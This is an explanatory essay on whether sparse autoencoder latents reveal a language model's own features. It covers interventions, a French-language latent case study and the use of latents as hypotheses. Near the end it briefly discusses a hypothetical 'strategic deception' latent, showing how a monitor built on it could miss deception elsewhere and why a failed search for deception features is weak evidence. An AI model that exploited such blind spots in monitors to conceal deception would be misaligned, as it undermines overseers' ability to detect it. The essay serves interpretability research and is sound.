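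Apollo Research illustrate the preference for sparsity with coloured shapes, much as Leask and colleagues did. An SAE with enough latents will learn a latent for each combination of colour and shape, even if later layers read the two separately. Sparsity can also favour separate latents over combined ones. Suppose three features from each of two groups are active at once, and a pair latent fires whenever both of its features, one from each group, are present. Nine pair latents would be active, compared with six separate latents. The SAE would then learn separate latents, which would be wrong if the network used pairs.

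Sparsity is probably still related to which features a network uses, because superposition works best when few features are active at once. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were trained only to store features compactly, so an SAE applied to them would be solving nearly the same problem. A language model is trained to predict text, and nobody knows how well sparsity identifies the features it uses.

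A good fit is some evidence for a dictionary, to the extent that a wrong dictionary would have fitted worse. It rules out dictionaries that leave most of the activations unexplained. But it rules out too few wrong dictionaries, since some SAEs explained about two-thirds of the variance in data with planted features while recovering almost none of them. Apollo Research say they have no conclusive argument, which is why their post's title includes "may be".

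### What weights and interventions add

The best objection is that interpreting a network is not a purely unsupervised problem. An interpreter can read the network's weights, observe its outputs and change its activations as it runs. The 2019 theorem concerns a method that sees only the images two programs produce, whereas someone who could read the programs' code could easily tell them apart.

For the ten neurons, this access reveals the direction that the next layer reads, which the activations alone don't. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations measures how the output responds to a small change in each of them, and it is always a multiple of that direction.

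Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, inferred the roles of latents from the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). They called a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if the scores were concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in each layer of the Gemma-2 models met this definition.

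To test these readings, Liu and Deng set each semantic latent to zero on the text that activated it most. As a control, they did the same to a non-semantic latent of matched size that was active at the same position. Zeroing the semantic latent changed the score of its associated token more than zeroing the control did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and at most 0.13 for controls.

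This is better evidence than a good fit, because the predictions came from the network's weights and the intervention could have refuted them. But Liu and Deng chose the latents because their directions point towards particular outputs, so an effect on those outputs is not very surprising. They also compared latents only with other latents. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a harder test: telling five real latents from five made-up ones with similar properties, without using the data set.

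Apollo Research reply that this objection supports their point, because if researchers need the network's computations to find its features, then activations alone weren't enough. This is a fair criticism of ordinary SAEs, but it does not rule out using an SAE to find candidate directions and then testing them with interventions.

Several decompositions can pass that test. Suppose later layers read redness along a direction c and squareness along a perpendicular direction s, and an SAE has a latent for red squares with direction (c + s)/√2. Adding one unit of this latent raises both readings by 0.71, so the output shifts towards "red square", as the label predicts. Adding c alone makes the output redder, as the label "red" predicts. Both labels pass, although the later layers do not read red squares as a separate feature.

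If later layers responded linearly, any pair of directions spanning the same plane would predict the effects of every intervention equally well. One pair can do better only if the response is nonlinear, for example if a neuron fires only when the readings along both directions are high. To test whether one pair does better, a researcher has to compare rival decompositions on the same interventions, not just show that one of them has an effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly argue that changing any component of a network may be sufficient to change behaviour, but the component may be neither necessary nor the only one that works.

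### Four claims and their evidence

Much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating different claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent correlates with a concept | Agreement between the latent's activity and labels on new text | Whether the network uses the latent |
| Changing the latent changes behaviour as predicted | Interventions with predictions fixed in advance, checks for side effects, and control directions | Whether another decomposition predicts as well |
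| The dictionary is stable | Retraining with other seeds and sizes | Whether the stable latents are the right ones |
| The latents are the network's own units | Better predictions of the network's computation than rival decompositions give | Whether an untried rival would do better |

One of these claims can be true of a latent while another is false. For example, a latent might strongly affect the model's behaviour but never reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, or it might reappear every time but have no effect on behaviour.

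Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so their estimate reflects how readers might interpret the claims, not how many are false.

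### A latent labelled "French text"

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires on French, and a researcher labels it "French text". *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for such latents in public SAEs for three language models. Deng, Wan and colleagues gave each model the same sentences in ten languages. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation in the other nine languages from its average in French, and ranked the latents by the difference. Translations are a good control, because without them a latent for Paris might look like a latent for French.

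A high rank is evidence that the latent correlates with French, but the label might still be wrong. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so "Romance languages" might describe it better. Average strength also doesn't show how often a latent fires, since an average of 2 could mean a strength of 2 on every word or 20 on one word in ten.

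The label "French text" is also vague, because it could describe latents that respond to different things. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), French latents in earlier layers tend to respond to word parts and verb endings, while those in later layers respond to sentence structure and the flow of conversation. A researcher should therefore check how often the latent fires on new French text, and how often it doesn't fire on Spanish, Italian, and English text about France.

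Claiming that a latent affects the model's behaviour requires evidence from an intervention. Deng and colleagues removed the component of each activation x along the latent's unit direction d, replacing x with x − (d·x)d. Removing the top two latents for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on other languages. Removing the French latents hardly changed predictions of Japanese, but at some layers it made predictions of Spanish much worse. This intervention also changes activations on which the latent is inactive, so strictly it tests the direction and not the latent's pattern of firing.

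In some layers, removing both French latents did more damage to French than the two separate removals combined. Deng and colleagues call this synergy. One possible explanation is that each latent can partly make up for the loss of the other, in which case neither is the only French latent.

Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a latent is necessary, sufficient and specific. Removing a latent for French should stop the model from writing French but shouldn't stop it from naming the capital of France. Activating the latent should make the model answer in French without changing the content of the answer. Deng and colleagues steered models from one language to another with separate steering vectors, and used the latents only to determine when to apply them. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that the latents are sufficient.

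To claim that the latent is stable, a researcher would have to train new SAEs with different seeds and sizes and look for a latent that matches it in both encoder and decoder directions. They might find one, because Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be more stable. A larger SAE could still split the latent into narrower ones, such as one for French verb endings and one for legal French. If the directions changed but always spanned the same small subspace, the researcher could claim a stable French subspace but not a stable French latent.

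Even if the latent passes all these tests, the researcher would still have to compare it with alternatives before claiming that it is one of the network's own units. One alternative is a pair of directions, one for Romance languages and one that distinguishes French from other Romance languages. Another is the difference between the average activations for French and for other languages. The latent should predict the behavior of later layers better than either alternative does.

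The SAE can do worse in such comparisons. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied translation in Gemma-3-4B. They took the activation at the last prompt position from a successful translation into English and copied it into a failed translation of the same content into another language. This raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8 points out of 100 at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. At layer 16, an activation from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so the effect depended on the language, not the content. Adding the difference between two average activations, which is a single direction, raised the similarity by 29.4 points.

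Yet no set of SAE latents reproduced the switch to English. Qian and Scherrer found the opposite for a distinction between related languages in later layers. Latents represented the distinction clearly, but changing the activation at the last position didn't change the output language. Changing the activations over the source sentence, in pairs of translations that share a source, didn't change the probability of the correct translation either. Someone who looked only at latents would have missed a direction that controls the output language and found others that don't control it at the last position.

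### Are there true features to find?

The most ambitious view is that true features exist and better methods will find them. In a strong version of this view, features are directions with specific functions, and every mechanism in a network can usefully be broken down into them. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a personal capacity, discusses this version.

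One can hold this view and still doubt SAEs. Apollo Research believes that a network has a definite set of features, and is trying to find the network's parts by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* likewise predicts that true features will be recognisable from the weights, as they are in toy models.

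However, true features might not be single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) explores whether some representations have several dimensions that can't be separated. It counts a representation as irreducible if it doesn't split into parts that are independent or that never occur together. An angle stored as a sine and a cosine meets this definition. An SAE might describe such a feature with many latents, none of which is the unit the network uses. This is a problem for the strong feature hypothesis but is compatible with true features of a more general kind.

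Another view is that no single level of description is the correct one. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi et al.) describes a resistor circuit that illustrates this. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 degrees and rises by 0.4 ohms per degree. At 45 degrees it is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes then gives a voltage of 22 volts. Resistance and voltage can be calculated from temperature and current, and the reverse is also true. A method that finds voltage has found a real property of the circuit, even though voltage can be calculated from current and resistance.

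Which quantity seems more basic also depends on what is connected to the circuit. A power supply may fix either the current or the voltage, and the other then follows from it. Similarly, one part of a language model might look up facts about particular animals while another compares animals by size. A dictionary of animals would suit the first part and a dictionary of attributes the second, so neither would be the network's only correct dictionary.

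This doesn't make every description valid. Temperature and resistance together are not enough to describe the circuit, because each determines the other and neither gives the current. A dictionary that leaves out something the network relies on is also inadequate, whatever level of description it uses.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". They also describe how explanations of small networks trained on group operations (rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock) have changed. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and proposed a framework that covers the two. These revisions are a reason to treat any current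 explanation as provisional. They are weaker evidence that several explanations are equally correct, because the latest one includes the earlier two, as one would expect if researchers were approaching a single answer.

The available evidence doesn't show which of these views is right. It would support the existence of true features if later layers consistently treated one set of directions differently from every alternative, and the pluralist view if different parts of the network required different dictionaries.

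### Latents as hypotheses

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs without claiming that their latents are unique. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have named in advance. They point out that most of the negative results come from tasks in which the concept is already known. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE latents did no better than those using the original activations on 113 detection tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. Researchers must already have a concept in mind to use these baselines, but they can use an SAE to find one.

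Movva and colleagues, for example, trained an SAE on vectors representing news headlines, selected latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe those latents. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a given subject attract more readers. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and that human raters found them more helpful.

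Such a hypothesis needs confirmation that doesn't depend on the latent. Peng and colleagues recommend labelling the data directly for the proposed concept and using those labels instead of the activations. If the latent misses half the headlines about protests, the labels will still include them. The labels should also cover new data, because among 10,000 latents unrelated to engagement, about 500 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and most of those would fail on a fresh sample.

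Researchers can further test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour by varying the model's input. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that a language model marks down job applicants with gaps in their employment. The researcher can write pairs of applications that differ only in the gap and compare the model's decisions. If the decisions differ consistently, the finding stands even if the latent was an arbitrary mixture that happened to draw attention to the right concept.

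However, confirming that a latent matches a concept doesn't confirm that the network uses that latent to represent it. Peng and colleagues say it is easy to check whether a proposed addition feature is active during addition, but that establishes only a correlation. The difference matters if someone later relies on the latent. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical latent for "strategic deception" found in a model playing Civilization and Risk. If the model really uses a more general feature for power dynamics, a monitor based on the latent could work in those games but miss deception elsewhere.

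Failing to find a feature among an SAE's latents is weak evidence that the network lacks it. The SAE may have too few latents to include the feature, especially if it is rare, or may spread it over several latents. The feature may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which no analysis of latents can examine. The switch to English that Qian and Scherrer studied was easy to produce with one direction, but a search through the latents would not have found it.

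How much a failed search counts against a feature's existence depends on how often the search succeeds when the feature is there. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a feature for deception. If the search method finds 90% of such features, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9%. If it finds 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%. A researcher can estimate the method's success rate by running the same search for concepts that classifiers trained on labelled data have already detected in the activations, though features nobody has labelled may be harder to find. Until someone has measured that rate, it is sensible to follow Barez and colleagues' advice and report that a particular search found no deception mechanism, along with what the search covered, instead of claiming that none exists.
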